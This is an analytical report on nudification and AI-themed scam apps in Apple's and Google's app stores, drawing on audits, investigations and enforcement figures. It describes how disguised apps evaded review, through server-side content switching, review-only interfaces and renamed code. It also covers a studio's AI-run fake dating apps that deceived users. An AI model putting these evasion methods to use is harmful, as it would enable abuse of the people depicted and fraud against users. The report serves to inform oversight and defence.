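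They then dropped 265 of the 420. The largest group, 82 apps, had no face-swap feature. Another 50 let users put a face only into pictures that the developer supplied, and 33 worked only on video, live camera footage or group photos. Most of the rest had disappeared from the store, crashed, or wouldn't run on the test devices. That left 155 apps, 85 on iPhones and 70 on Android, that would accept any two pictures a user chose, which lets someone target a particular person.

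Each test tried to put the face of a clothed person on a nude body. The researchers generated the faces with an image model and took the bodies from a website of AI-generated pornography, after checking that the pictures didn't show real people. They made four pairs, one each for a man and a woman with lighter skin and a man and a woman with darker skin, because earlier work had found that nudity filters perform unevenly across sex and skin tone. They paid for face swaps where an app charged for them. If a swap failed with a vague error message, they repeated it with clothed pictures only. If the clothed swap worked, they concluded that a filter had blocked the nude one, and if it also failed, they classed the app as broken and excluded it.

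| Result | iPhone apps | Android apps | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe: all four nude swaps worked | 68 (80%) | 41 (59%) | 109 (70%) |
| Partly safe: some worked | 7 (8%) | 9 (13%) | 16 (10%) |
| Safe: none worked | 10 (12%) | 20 (29%) | 30 (19%) |

Eight of the 16 partly safe apps failed only on a person with darker skin. One was Reface, the most popular app in the sample, with more than 100 million Android installs. On both iPhone and Android, its filter blocked three of the four pairs but let through the man with darker skin. A reviewer who tested it with only one picture, of a light-skinned woman, would have passed it.

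The gap between the stores is statistically significant (p = 0.012). Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's policy on AI-generated content may explain it, because Apple had no equivalent rule when they ran their tests. That is plausible, but a single search term may also have returned different kinds of apps in each store. Apple has since changed its guidelines, so repeating the audit could help show whether policy explains the gap.

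The researchers also found nothing on the apps' store pages or in their legal documents that would let a reviewer identify the unsafe ones. None of the 155 descriptions mentioned nudification. Many encouraged users to swap faces with celebrities (63 apps) or with friends and family (45 apps), but safe and unsafe apps did this at statistically similar rates. Popular apps were no safer than less popular ones.

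Terms of service did not help either. Neither store requires them, and only 106 of the 155 apps had any. Of these, 52 prohibited obscene or sexually explicit content, 38 required users to get consent from the people in their pictures, and 17 had rules specifically about misusing the AI. Apps with such clauses were no more likely to have a working filter than apps without them. Some apps displayed a warning against explicit uploads but still generated nude images.

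Payment may be a partial exception. Of the 109 unsafe apps, 61 charged for face swapping, compared with nine of the 30 safe ones, though the researchers didn't test whether that difference is statistically significant. Anyone who tries only the free features will miss many unsafe apps, as TTP's researchers presumably did in January and April. A store reviewer whose test account doesn't include the paid features would miss them too.

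The developers' locations support the worry that national laws will struggle to reach the people who make these apps if the stores don't stop them. Only three of the 70 Android developers gave a US address, and the most common locations were India, China and Vietnam. According to their privacy policies, 81 apps process faces on a server and 17 do it on the phone. Developers of the server-based apps can add a filter or shut the feature down for everyone who already has the app, while the phone-based apps would keep working even if their developers went out of business.

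The 70% figure covers only apps that appeared for one search term and accept two still images. It leaves out video swappers, which may be worse. Some apps may also treat AI-generated test images differently from real photos. But unsafe apps still make up 26% of all 420 search results, a total that includes apps that couldn't swap faces or wouldn't start.

Zeng told Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, that the scale was "pretty surprising" but the reasons for it were less so. According to Zeng, the underlying models weren't designed to prevent this use, and neither the developers nor Apple and Google take precautions to make up for it.

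### Companion apps modelled on real people

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend or partner, often with a face and a voice. *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) found 489 of these apps in the two stores. It studied how the apps can harm their users and how users can harm others with them.

For the second risk, the researchers checked the features of a sample of 30 apps. According to Indicator, 14 let users upload a picture of a real person to serve as the companion or shape how it looks. Three accepted a voice recording. Nineteen could generate images, and nine could generate explicit ones. The researchers also found almost 150 ads on Meta's platforms promising companions that look like "someone you know" or "someone you shouldn't". Brigham told Indicator that the apps seem to rely on the affected people to report abuse. As with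 nudify apps, those people are unlikely to find out about the abuse.

These numbers describe features and don't show how many apps would produce a nude of a real person. An app could accept a photo and generate explicit images but still refuse to combine the two. Fourteen apps take photos and nine make explicit images, so anywhere from none to nine could do both. TTP tested one such app, Kindroid, in April. After the researchers built a companion from a photo, the app blocked a request for a topless selfie but supplied one in a bikini. Kindroid's maker said the filter had worked "exactly as designed" and that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition".

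The study therefore identifies a type of app that a search for nudify tools or face swappers would mostly miss, but it does not provide a count that can be added to the other counts.

### What the download and revenue figures measure

Each TTP report included large totals from AppMagic, a company that estimates apps' downloads and revenue. These totals are the least informative figures, although headlines and campaigners repeat them most.

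| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | "nudify", "undress" and others, plus a CNBC list | 7 | 14, some blocked |
| Results tested per term | not stated | 10 | 15 |
| Paid features tested | no | no | some |
| Nudify apps found | 64 | 18 on Apple, 20 on Google in the main searches | 135 |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| App revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
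| Revenue per download | $0.17 | $0.25 | $0.71 |

The totals count every download an app has ever had, whatever the user wanted it for. They include people who downloaded a photo editor to remove a lamp post from a picture, because the same editor can also remove clothes. The October total of 5.5 billion downloads amounts to two for every three people alive, or about 41 million per app. Nudify tools with that many downloads would be among the most popular software in the world, so most of the total must come from mainstream photo and video apps.

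The January figures also support this. TTP gave download counts for seven apps it described in detail, which together had about 34 million downloads, or 5% of the total. Reface alone probably accounts for at least another 100 million. Bodiva, the closest to a pure nudify app, accounts for about 10,000.

There may well be more nudify apps than there were a year ago, but the three sets of totals can't show this because they weren't collected in the same way. An app's lifetime downloads can't fall, yet the total dropped by almost a third between January and April because the sample had changed. The number of apps rose from 64 in January to 135 in October, but TTP used different search terms in October and paid for some features, and the January count also drew on CNBC's list.

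Apple and Google keep only a commission on the $3.9 billion in revenue that TTP reported for nudify apps. *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026), by the campaign director of the advocacy group UltraViolet, cites TTP but says the two companies together made that amount. If AppMagic's figure is what users paid, a 30% commission on all of it would be about $1.2 billion, and the true amount is lower because many developers pay 15%. Most of the commission would also have come from people paying for ordinary features.

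The correct number still matters for the Willingness premise. TTP suggests that the stores may lack vigilance because they earn money from these apps, but this is hard to believe for the most blatant ones. WonderSnap, with templates called "tear clothes" and "bend over", had earned $50,000 in total, so the stores' share was at most $15,000, which is less than a scandal costs either company in staff time. The incentive is more credible for large mainstream editing apps, where the commission is worth having and a strict filter might annoy paying customers. A ban is also hardest to justify for those apps.

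### How well the stores detect nudify apps

There is strong evidence that the stores currently do poorly at recognising harmful apps, the first half of the Detection premise. Store reviewers approved every app in these studies, and many of the apps would make a nude on the first request. The counts are also minimums, because a search for "face swap" won't find an app that poses as a workout coach. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reported a network of more than 400 disguised apps and websites.

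Apple and Google can detect these apps. Daffalla and colleagues, a team of three academics, sorted 155 face-swap apps with only eight pictures, a few phones and some small payments, which averaged $5.47 for the unsafe apps that charged. They had no special access, source code or cooperation from developers. Apple and Google also seemed to have little difficulty once someone gave them a list, as they removed dozens of apps within days. The stores miss face swappers that make explicit nudes mostly because they don't test for them.

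Detection is harder for apps that stop short of full nudity because people disagree about what should be detected. TTP's tallies include both apps that make pornography and apps that draw a bikini. According to EconoTimes, the group didn't say how many of its 135 apps could produce full nudity, and Apple objected to calling some of the editing apps nudification tools. Assessments of a single app, Reface, also differed. TTP counted it as a nudify app because of its bikini and Playboy templates. The company's lawyer says Google investigated and found it fully compliant. Daffalla and colleagues rated it partly safe because of a flaw that neither of the others mentioned.

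None of the five studies could measure how often Apple and Google wrongly reject harmless apps, such as photo editors, because they sampled only apps that the stores had accepted. A cruder rule that banned every app in the face-swap audit's sample would remove 30 that had blocked all four nude swaps, along with the 125 that hadn't.

Daffalla and colleagues recommend that the stores regularly test a sample of their AI image apps. A store that drew the sample at random from all its image apps, instead of searching for suspicious words, could estimate what proportion of them can produce a nude. It could repeat the test each year to see whether its rules were working. Apple and Google have the full lists of apps needed to draw such a sample, but outside researchers don't.

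## Why harmful apps pass review

Many of the nudify apps in the outside audits probably passed review because no reviewer asked them for a nude picture, and the stores could fix that by testing more. Better testing at submission would not catch apps that look harmless when the reviewer opens them and turn harmful afterwards.

### A check at one moment

App review examines one version of an app at one time. This made sense when most of an app's behaviour was in the code on the phone, because developers had to submit an update for review to change it. In many AI apps, the code on the phone does little more than send the user's photo and request to the developer's server and display the result. On the server, the developer chooses the model, the instructions sent to it with each request, and the strictness of the filter. Changing any of these can change the app's behaviour for all users within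 minutes, without an update for the store to review.

Apple only asks developers to keep their servers running "during review", so a reviewer can't know whether the same services will be running a week later. An app also isn't suspicious just because its content depends on a setting outside the app. Apple's April 2026 guidelines let an app that carried users' posts from a website show incidental sexual content if that content stayed hidden until the user turned it on at the website.

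An AI app can also change without its developer intending it, because many developers rent a model from a larger company, which can replace the model at any time. Some developers, like the one in Tokyo that relied on xAI's model, don't know what the model can do. Outputs are partly random too, so an image model may refuse a request and comply with the same request a minute later.

### The pet portraits that weren't

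The clearest case of deliberate switching became public on November 2, 2026, when WIRED reported on a network of more than 400 apps and web domains that Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at the nonprofit AI Forensics, had traced. The apps offered pet portraits, new hairstyles, language lessons or workout coaching. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarised WIRED's main example, an app called Viefur that sold 130 digital coins for about $4. Users could spend the coins to turn a photo of a pet into a human-like portrait. Viefur also had a hidden interface with dozens of pornographic templates, some depicting sexual violence, into which users could insert a photo of a real person.

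A remote server decided which version of an app each user saw, according to *More Than 400 Apps and Domains Hid Abusive Deepfake Tools, Investigation Finds* (Patel, 2026). AI Forensics examined one app in detail, and a Taiwanese news report, *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), described its findings. Anyone who installed the app from its ordinary Google Play page got a hairstyle and outfit editor, while people who came through the network's ads on Facebook or Instagram might get the deepfake generator instead. The researchers didn't establish every condition that brought up the hidden version.

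The ads were central to the business because they showed customers what the store page hid. Bouchaud identified more than 84,000 ads since January 2026 that fit the network's pattern. Customers who came through the ads knew what they wanted, so the network's download figures, though small, are probably a better measure of demand for fake nudes than the billions of downloads in TTP's October total.

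According to 林, AI Forensics found 444 app records in all, but only 27 of these apps were on Google Play and 21 on the App Store on September 11, 2026. The 27 Google Play apps had more than 350,000 downloads in total, including over 100,000 for DiffAI. Many of the 27 were rated suitable for all ages.

WIRED linked the network to Chinese developers and to KeLing Technology Limited, a company registered in Hong Kong. Nobody replied to emails sent to addresses connected to the company, and Gangwar noted that it reportedly erased its visible ties to the apps after WIRED contacted it. Bouchaud believes that a single operator ran "hundreds of disposable apps and domains". The apps began to appear in late 2025 and multiplied in spring 2026, when the operator at one point registered about 30 websites for them each week.

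Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said it barred KeLing from buying ads in 2025 because the company did not obey a legal demand to stop. The ads continued under false payer names. After WIRED sent the domains to Meta and Apple, Meta took action against 11,600 advertising accounts and blocked 209 apps from advertising, and Apple removed 19 apps, including Viefur. Google had already removed most of the apps before WIRED contacted it, and it didn't comment.

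Apple's spokesperson, Adam Dema, said the apps "complied with our rules when we reviewed them" and that the developers later replaced the website content that the apps displayed. According to AI Forensics, the server showed different versions to different people. If the developers replaced the content for everyone, Apple could have found the pornography by reopening the app a month after approval. If the server varied the content by user, a reviewer who reopened the app would have seen pet portraits again, and it is doubtful that the apps ever complied, because Apple's rules already banned hidden features. Both accounts could be true, of different apps or of the same app at different times.

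### What the yearly totals count

Apple and Google point to their enforcement totals as evidence that review works. Apple rejected over 2 million of 9.1 million submissions in 2025, including 443,000 for privacy violations and 22,000 for undocumented features, according to iClarified's *Apple Blocked $2.2 Billion in Fraudulent App Store Transactions in 2025* (2026). It also closed 193,000 developer accounts and turned down more than 138,000 applications to open one.

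Google (2026) reported that in 2025 it stopped more than 1.75 million apps that violated its policies and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* compared these figures with those from the two previous years.

| Google Play | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps blocked before publication | 2.28 million | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
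| Developer accounts banned | 333,000 | 158,000 | 80,000 |

BusinessGhana's *Google says its AI systems helped deter Play Store malware in 2025* relays Google's explanation for the fall, which is that its AI defences have discouraged bad developers from trying. That may be right, but the number of blocked apps would also fall if Google caught a smaller share of the bad apps submitted. For example, the 1.75 million apps Google reported blocking in 2025 could be 95% of about 1.84 million bad apps, with some 90,000 getting through, or 70% of 2.5 million, with 750,000 getting through.

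Gizmochina (2026) reported that Google runs over 10,000 checks on every app before publication, but that number doesn't show whether any of the checks would detect a clothes-fitting app that generates nude images.

Apple publishes one figure that resembles a count of the apps its review missed. It removed nearly 59,000 apps in 2025 for bait-and-switch behaviour, according to Daily Tribune's *Apple rejects 2M risky apps* (2026), and had presumably approved all of them. The figure excludes bait-and-switch apps that Apple has yet to notice, and it may have little to do with fake nudes. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple says it blocked $2.2B in fraud on the App Store* reports that these apps had changed to enable financial fraud. When WIRED asked about the disguised nudify apps, Apple replied that it had suspended tens of thousands of apps for bait-and-switch tactics over the past year. If that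 was the same count, it mostly reflected Apple's work against scams.

A store can't calculate its miss rate, the share of harmful submissions that reviewers approve, from the apps it caught. It could estimate the rate by having its own staff submit disguised test apps under invented developer names and counting the approvals. Airport security agencies run a similar test when they send inspectors through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Neither Apple nor Google publishes results of this kind.

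### Why most flags would be wrong

Even a very accurate filter can flag mostly harmless apps when harmful ones are rare. Suppose a store receives 100,000 submissions, about four days' worth for Apple, and 100 of them are harmful. Suppose also that automated review catches 95% of the harmful apps and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful apps | Harmless apps |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 100 | 99,900 |
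| Flagged | 95 | 1,998 |
| Passed | 5 | 97,902 |

The filter classifies 98% of submissions correctly, but only 95 of the 2,093 apps it flags (4.5%) are harmful, because harmless apps outnumber harmful ones by almost a thousand to one. A store that automatically rejected every flagged app would block 21 harmless apps for each harmful one.

So people have to check the flags. At roughly 520 a day, that is affordable for Apple or Google, but human reviewers make mistakes too. If they correctly reject 90% of the harmful apps and wrongly reject 5% of the harmless ones, they would stop about 86 harmful apps and reject about 100 harmless ones. Compared with rejecting every flagged app, human review would cut wrongful rejections by 95% but would let through another nine or ten harmful apps, and more than half of the final rejections would still be mistakes. The 90% may be optimistic, since reviewers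 who see 21 false alarms for every real case could fall into the habit of clicking "approve".

The same filter does much better where harmful apps are common. In the audit by Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 109 of 155 face-swap apps made a nude from every test pair. If the other 46 apps are counted as harmless, the filter would flag about 104 apps in that sample correctly and one wrongly. Stores therefore have good reason to focus their expensive tests on image generators and face swappers instead of spreading them evenly across all apps. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) quoted Apple as saying that it uses AI to compare apps and pick out suspicious changes in updates, so that its human reviewers can focus on the cases that need them.

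None of this helps with apps that are disguised during review. If 20 of the 100 harmful apps showed reviewers only pet portraits, the filter would catch 76 of the other 80 and miss 24 in total. Even a perfect filter would miss those 20. Stores can stop them only by discouraging developers from submitting them or by finding them after approval.

### The threat of losing the account

Apple strengthened the deterrent on October 16, 2026, about two weeks before WIRED's report, with guideline 2.5.19. It forbids developers from misrepresenting an app during review and then changing it after approval. The penalties are removal of the app and expulsion from the Apple Developer Program, which developers must join to publish in the App Store.

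Much of guideline 2.5.19 is old, and Apple says it "clarifies" a longstanding policy. Guideline 2.3.1 already banned hidden features and made "egregious or repeated behavior" grounds for expulsion. Apple's summary of 2.5.19 doesn't include that condition, so a first offence may now be enough for expulsion.

The guideline is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. It may do little against an operator like the one Bouchaud described, who was already breaking the older rule and had built hundreds of apps, and could easily do without any one of them. Developers with a real business under a single name have more to fear from expulsion. That should deter an established photo-editing company from quietly loosening its filter after approval, but it also means a mistaken expulsion can do serious harm, as in the dispute over the AI photo developer whose account Apple closed without naming an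 app.

Apple's wording could also apply to honest AI developers. Its example of the banned conduct is adding features that weren't in the version Apple reviewed. An honest developer who switches to a better image model on the server may do this, because the new model can draw things the old one couldn't. Apple's summary concerns developers who misrepresent their apps, which should protect honest developers, but Apple's reviewers decide what counts as misrepresentation.

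### Looking again after approval

Google says it keeps monitoring apps once they are in its store. It removed most of the network's apps before WIRED contacted it, which is the best available evidence that this monitoring works, although Google hasn't explained how it found them. But the removals were slow. DiffAI dates from December 2025, and Google removed it only shortly before WIRED made contact. By then a user had warned in a public Google Play review that the app contained "templates for creating CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). Google could have acted on that warning without any technical detection.

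Apple still had 21 of the network's apps in its store on September 11. It finds some nudify apps on its own, as it apparently did before TTP's October report, but it hasn't published how often it re-examines apps or what prompts it to.

Rechecking an app helps only if the reviewer sees what customers see. Someone who reinstalled the hairstyle app that AI Forensics investigated from its store page would have found a hairstyle app each time. The researchers discovered the network by following links in explicit ads on Meta's platforms. Apple and Google could do the same and share what they find with Meta. In 2025, Meta announced that it would share web addresses that break its nudify rules with other technology companies. It isn't public whether Meta told Apple or Google about KeLing when it banned the company that year.

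### Test prompts on live apps

Ordinary nudify apps need a simpler check, in which a tester opens the live app, uploads a suitable test picture and asks for a nude. The face-swap audit is strong evidence that this works, even for a small team with no special access.

Testing apps with prompts can catch careless developers, who make up most of the cases in the audits. The store has to repeat the test because the developer can change the model or the filter at any time. It would also have to test several kinds of picture, because filters like Reface's work better on some kinds than others. The prompts don't expose a disguised app, because they would reach only its harmless cover, such as a pet-portrait tool.

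No published figures show what happens to the number of unsafe apps when a store tests its live image apps regularly.

### Finding the owner behind many accounts

Removing apps one at a time can't keep up with an operator who makes them in bulk. The network had 27 apps on Google Play in September, and at its peak it registered about 30 new websites for apps in a single week. If most of those became apps that passed review, the network could have replaced all 27 in about a week.

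Linking accounts that share an owner would let a store remove them together. Work by outside researchers suggests that this is feasible. Bouchaud connected 444 app records through traces shared by their websites, and Maël Le Touz of the security company Infoblox identified almost 500 linked domains. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, also found that a fairly small number of connected groups often run nudify websites on shared infrastructure. Apple and Google have better information than any of these researchers, because they hold each developer's identity details and know where its earnings go.

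Google already closes accounts related to one it has banned, and Apple says its systems look for similarities between apps. Neither company reports how many accounts it closes this way, and dozens of the network's apps were nonetheless on sale in September. Meta's experience suggests that platforms can also fail to use connections they already know about. Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found that at least 5,909 of the ads promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had previously reported to Meta.

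Wrongly linking developer accounts can do more damage than wrongly rejecting an app, because it can end a developer's entire business. Unrelated developers often use the same hosting company, hire the same contractor or start from the same purchased template. Few developers belong to genuine networks, so most automatic matches on weak evidence would be false. A store would do better to have a person inspect a linked account than to close it because of the link.

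### Reports from outside

Reports from researchers and journalists have the best record of getting apps removed. Both stores removed dozens of apps after TTP's reports, and Apple removed more after WIRED's inquiry. ForkLog reported that Apple restored two of the apps it took down in January after their developers fixed the problems, which is a reasonable outcome for a dual-use app.

The reports have done less to change review. After the April findings, neither company answered the Tech Transparency Project's question about how nudify apps were getting through. The remedy depends on whether the store never tested an app or tested it before the developer changed the server. If a store only deletes the apps on a researcher's list, the next batch can pass review in the same way. Similar apps and ads were still appearing when WIRED finished its investigation.

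## Scam apps that trade on AI

Scam apps should be easier for Apple and Google to find than nudify apps. A scam app cheats its own user, who can write a bad review, report the developer or ask for a refund, whereas the person hurt by a nudify app has usually never installed it.

Four kinds of scam use AI as bait:

- Copies of a well-known AI product, which use a similar name or icon to take the real one's downloads and payments.
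- Fleeceware, which charges a high recurring subscription for something free or trivial.
- Fake AI investment apps, which show invented profits so that people deposit more money.
- Malware posing as an AI tool, which steals messages, passwords or bank codes.

Some apps belong in more than one group, since a copy can also charge fleeceware prices. Another group came to light in 2026, made up of dating apps that sold conversations with AI characters posing as real people.

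### Copies of Sora, ChatGPT and Muse

In autumn 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app that makes AI videos, for iPhone users in the US and Canada who had an invite code. Many people wanted it but couldn't get in. Within days the App Store offered more than a dozen other apps with "Sora" in their names, according to data from the research company Appfigures cited in BusinessGhana's *Sora copycats flooded Apple’s App Store and some still remain*. Storyboard18's *Fake ‘Sora’ apps flood Apple’s App Store despite crackdown* reported that nearly all were existing apps whose developers renamed them in an update after the launch. Apple reviews updates, so its reviewers had a chance to notice the copied name.

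One copy, "Sora 2 – AI Video Generator", gained more than 50,000 installs after the launch. Another reached ninth place in the store's photo and video chart, according to BGR's *Beware Of Sora 2 App Clones Out In The Wild*. EMARKETER's *Sora copycats expose a growing App Store scam economy* put the total at nearly 300,000 installs and more than $160,000 in revenue before Apple stepped in. That is about 53 cents per install, so presumably most people paid nothing and a few bought a subscription. Some copies vanished or went back to their old names within days, while others stayed up.

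Copies seem to do best where the real product is missing. According to heise online's *App Store*, ChatGPT clones were a steady problem from the chatbot's launch in November 2022 until OpenAI released an official app in May 2023, although a later clone still passed review and climbed the charts. In September 2026, an app called Muse AI reached number 20 in Apple's Mac App Store. Its description followed the one for Meta's AI agent Muse almost line by line. *Not Muse in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) pointed out that the real Muse wasn't in the Mac store, so the copy had no competition.

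This makes copies easier to detect than nudify apps. A reviewer can see a name and icon without generating any images, and the most likely targets are products in the news that the store doesn't yet carry. But it is hard to avoid removing honest apps too. Many developers sell "wrappers", which pass a user's messages to another company's model, and need to name that model. A ban on the word "ChatGPT" would have removed an app called ChatGPT Wrapper, which the security company Appknox examined and judged unofficial but not fake because it was open about what it was.

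### A subscription for almost nothing

Fleeceware is harder to call fraud, because the app does something and the store displays the price. AI fleeceware dates from 2023, when a researcher at the security company Sophos followed an ad in a news app to "Chat GBT" on Google Play. Its logo resembled OpenAI's, and its developers claimed to have "trained a model called Chat GPT". The app was free to install and full of ads, but it locked after three uses and prompted users to subscribe. Google Play no longer lists it.

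The method was still in use in September 2026, though the best-documented recent example isn't an AI app. "Update My Phone & Apps: Guide" had a free button that opened the iPhone's settings and charged $15 a week for everything else. *App Store Scam* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the developer Jeff Johnson, who listed as warning signs the app's lack of a website, its privacy policy on a free Google page, and its three-day trial, the shortest Apple allows. A user who forgot to cancel would pay $780 in a year, of which Apple would keep $117 or $234, depending on the commission rate.

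Johnson says all the scams use a three-day trial. Legitimate apps may use one too, so a store would need other signs of a scam before removing an app.

### The trading app with no trading in it

Check Point, a security company, traced a fake AI investment app called O-PCOPRO from first contact to theft. The operation began in October 2025 with text messages that impersonated a financial firm, promised returns above 70% and linked to a WhatsApp group. Two "experts" with AI-generated faces ran the group, which had about 90 members. Check Point believes that language models wrote much of the conversation, which was in fluent Hebrew. Every day the group posted winning trades after the market had closed, including one at a price that the stock never reached on the claimed date.

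After some weeks the experts offered members a place on an AI trading platform that could supposedly return 370% to 700% within months. Members installed the app from Apple's or Google's store. It asked for their ID number and a photo of the document, then for a deposit by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The app contained no trading code, and the balances and profits it showed came from the operators' server. Victims lost their deposits and gave the operators enough information to impersonate them.

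Google removed the app on its own initiative. In January, Salmon (2026) reported in *AI-driven 'Truman Show' trading scam hits app stores* that Apple's version was still available when Check Point assessed it.

An app like this only displays a website, so a malware scan has nothing to find. Checking the company's paperwork might have worked better. The company behind O-PCOPRO cited registrations that it had filled in itself, and they didn't authorise it to handle investments. A reviewer who asked for a financial licence and looked it up with the regulator would probably have stopped the app without understanding the rest of the scheme.

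Fake trading apps had reached both stores before. Monsanto's *Fake trading apps on Google Play and App Store* (2024) described research by the security company Group-IB that tied several to "pig butchering", in which fraudsters spend weeks gaining a victim's trust before taking their money. The consumer group Which? found four scam cryptocurrency apps in the two stores and linked two of them to a known fraud called Quantum AI, according to Ramsey's *Notorious crypto scam found masquerading on app stores*.

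Police in the Indian state of Rajasthan nonetheless told the public in June 2026 to download apps only from official stores, according to the news agency IANS (2026, *AI Deepfakes & Fake Investment Apps*). The advice is still sensible, but O-PCOPRO's operators relied on people trusting official stores because they had heard it.

### Dating apps staffed by AI

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a network of fake dating apps misused its Claude models. A studio in China had built more than 20 of the apps, mainly for American users. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI characters exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. That is an average of up to 94 messages per person.

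CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026) reported that the apps promised real people, but three in four profiles were AI. Hired workers took over when a user wanted a video call. Chatting used up credits, and users bought more inside the app.

凤凰网's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists the ways the studio got past the stores:

- It built an interface that appeared only during review.
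- It hid links to outside payment services until review was over.
- It gave the parts of each app's code different names, to defeat the checks that Apple and Google use to spot similar apps.

Anthropic could see the fraud because the characters ran on its models. It banned the accounts and told Apple and Google which apps were involved. App reviewers don't see the characters' conversations, so a company that supplies AI models may be better placed than a store to catch this kind of scam.

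### Malware with an AI label

The stores seem to handle malware better. TelecomTalk reported that the security company Kaspersky had detected over 92,000 attacks in 2026 by malware disguised as AI apps. Fake ChatGPT apps made up 49% of them, and fake versions of Claude and Gemini 18% each. Kaspersky counted detected attacks, not victims or apps in the official stores. The security company Zimperium found that criminals often promote fake ChatGPT apps for Android through unofficial channels.

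WhatsApp Plus is an unauthorised, modified version of WhatsApp. Malwarebytes' *Attack of the clones* reported that some variants lure users with false claims of AI features. Appknox explained that once the app has access to a phone's text messages, it can intercept a bank's verification codes or register new accounts in the user's name. Malwarebytes advises people to avoid such apps by using only official stores. An automated scan can look for code that reads text messages and sends them elsewhere, but not for a false profit on a web page.

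### What the victims lose

Official figures for scam losses cover every channel, not just apps. Americans lost more than $632 million to AI investment scams in 2025 (Chowdhury, 2026, *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million*). The UK's Financial Conduct Authority warned in November 2026 that AI investment scams had risen by almost 400% in a year. Investment Week's *FCA sounds alarm as AI investment scams rise nearly 400%* (2026) put the average fraud victim's loss at £28,000. Romance scam losses rose 38% in a year to nearly $1 billion, according to FBI figures reported by KSL.

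None of these totals separates money lost through store apps from money lost through websites or phone calls. In September 2026, for example, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued two fake AI trading platforms over losses of more than $15 million. Claims Journal's *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (2026) describes them as sites that drew in customers through WhatsApp groups and does not mention an app store. The Sora copies took $160,000 in total, less than the combined losses of six average British fraud victims. Copies and fleeceware probably take small sums from many people, while investment apps take large sums from a few.

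### Whether complaints get scams removed faster

Fake versions of Meta's Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to run advertisements on Facebook, provide the clearest test of how the stores respond to a complaint. They weren't AI apps, but they used the same bait-and-switch. *Fake Meta Ads Manager in the App Store* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the account of Hussein Saleh, who investigated them. Apple had approved the apps as a quotes tool, a shop ledger and an audience map. On a user's phone they became "Meta Ads Manager", opened Facebook's real login page and took over the logged-in session. Within four hours of logging in with a test account, Saleh had lost its advertising account, and posts promoting dangerous organisations had appeared in its name.

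Saleh reported the scheme to Apple in July 2025 and supplied samples and recordings. Apple took those apps down individually, but its security team closed the report, saying another team handled repeat offenders. In November 2026 Saleh found 19 new apps, released within 12 days. One of them, two weeks old and with no ratings, held the paid slot above Meta's own app in a search for "ads manager". Apple removed all 19 the day after Saleh published.

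| Apps | What alerted the store | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Ads Managers, 2025 | Saleh's private report | Apple removed those apps, and new ones appeared |
| Fake Ads Managers, 2026 | Saleh's article | Apple removed all 19 in a day |
| Muse AI | a blog post | gone in about a day, while other lookalikes stayed |
| Nudify apps, January 2026 | a list from the Tech Transparency Project | each store removed just over half |
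| Disguised nudify network | WIRED's questions to Apple | Apple removed 19, and Google had already removed most |

Scam apps don't fare noticeably worse here than nudify apps. In both groups, Apple acted quickly once an outsider had published a finding or was about to, and new apps of the same type kept getting through. But there are only five cases, all of which became public. If refund requests led a store to remove a scam in its first week, nobody would have written about it. Johnson, quoted by Tsai, makes the opposite point that many scams may go unnoticed by both reviewers and the press. Apple and Google could settle this by publishing the typical time between an app's first fraud complaint and its removal.

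Complaints are likely to come late. Someone whose trading app shows a profit has no reason to complain until they try to withdraw it, when, according to the Rajasthan police, the operators block the withdrawal and demand more fees. A user who believes a match on a dating app is real won't report it either. The Chinese studio even flagged users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot, so it may have known about a likely complaint before any store did. Bad reviews also take time to build up, and an operator can replace an app within days.

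### The tools a store has against scams

Payment records should help most against fleeceware and paid copies. When users subscribe through the store, the store has records of the price, the length of the trial, how soon people cancel and how many request refunds. A $15-a-week app with many refund requests in its first month deserves another review, regardless of its description.

The signal is weaker than it could be because getting a refund takes effort. Deleting an app from Google Play doesn't cancel its subscription, and iPhone users have to cancel and then apply to Apple separately for a refund, as the Taiwanese reporter 林 explained in *AI交友App詐騙* (2026). Some victims will cancel without seeking a refund, and the store will record an ordinary cancellation. Stores could capture many of these cases by asking people who cancel whether the app misled them.

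Payment records don't help with O-PCOPRO, because its victims paid by bank transfer or cryptocurrency. The developer's identity matters more for that kind of fraud, since a store knows who opened each account and can check whether that fits what the app is supposed to be. The fake Ads Manager in the paid slot, for example, came from an account in an individual's name, although the real Ads Manager is a Meta product.

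People who buy outside the app stores have less protection. Markovic (2026), in *Scammers use genuine Google sign-ins to sell costly, unverified AI subscriptions*, reported on more than 100 websites that sold fake AI subscriptions for up to $2,000 a year. The sellers used a $249 toolkit and Google's real sign-in screen, which makes a site look official even though no store has reviewed it. Stricter stores might push some scammers to sites like these, though the scammers would lose the trust that a store listing brings.

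### More apps to check

AI coding tools let people describe an app in plain words and have software write it. *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, an article by Tilley, cites data from the research company Sensor Tower showing that the number of new App Store apps fell 48% between 2016 and 2024, then rose 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026 there were 235,800, up 84% on a year earlier. TechSpot reported almost 560,000 for the first half of 2026, most of them apparently of low quality. That is about 3,100 a day, up from about 1,600 in 2025.

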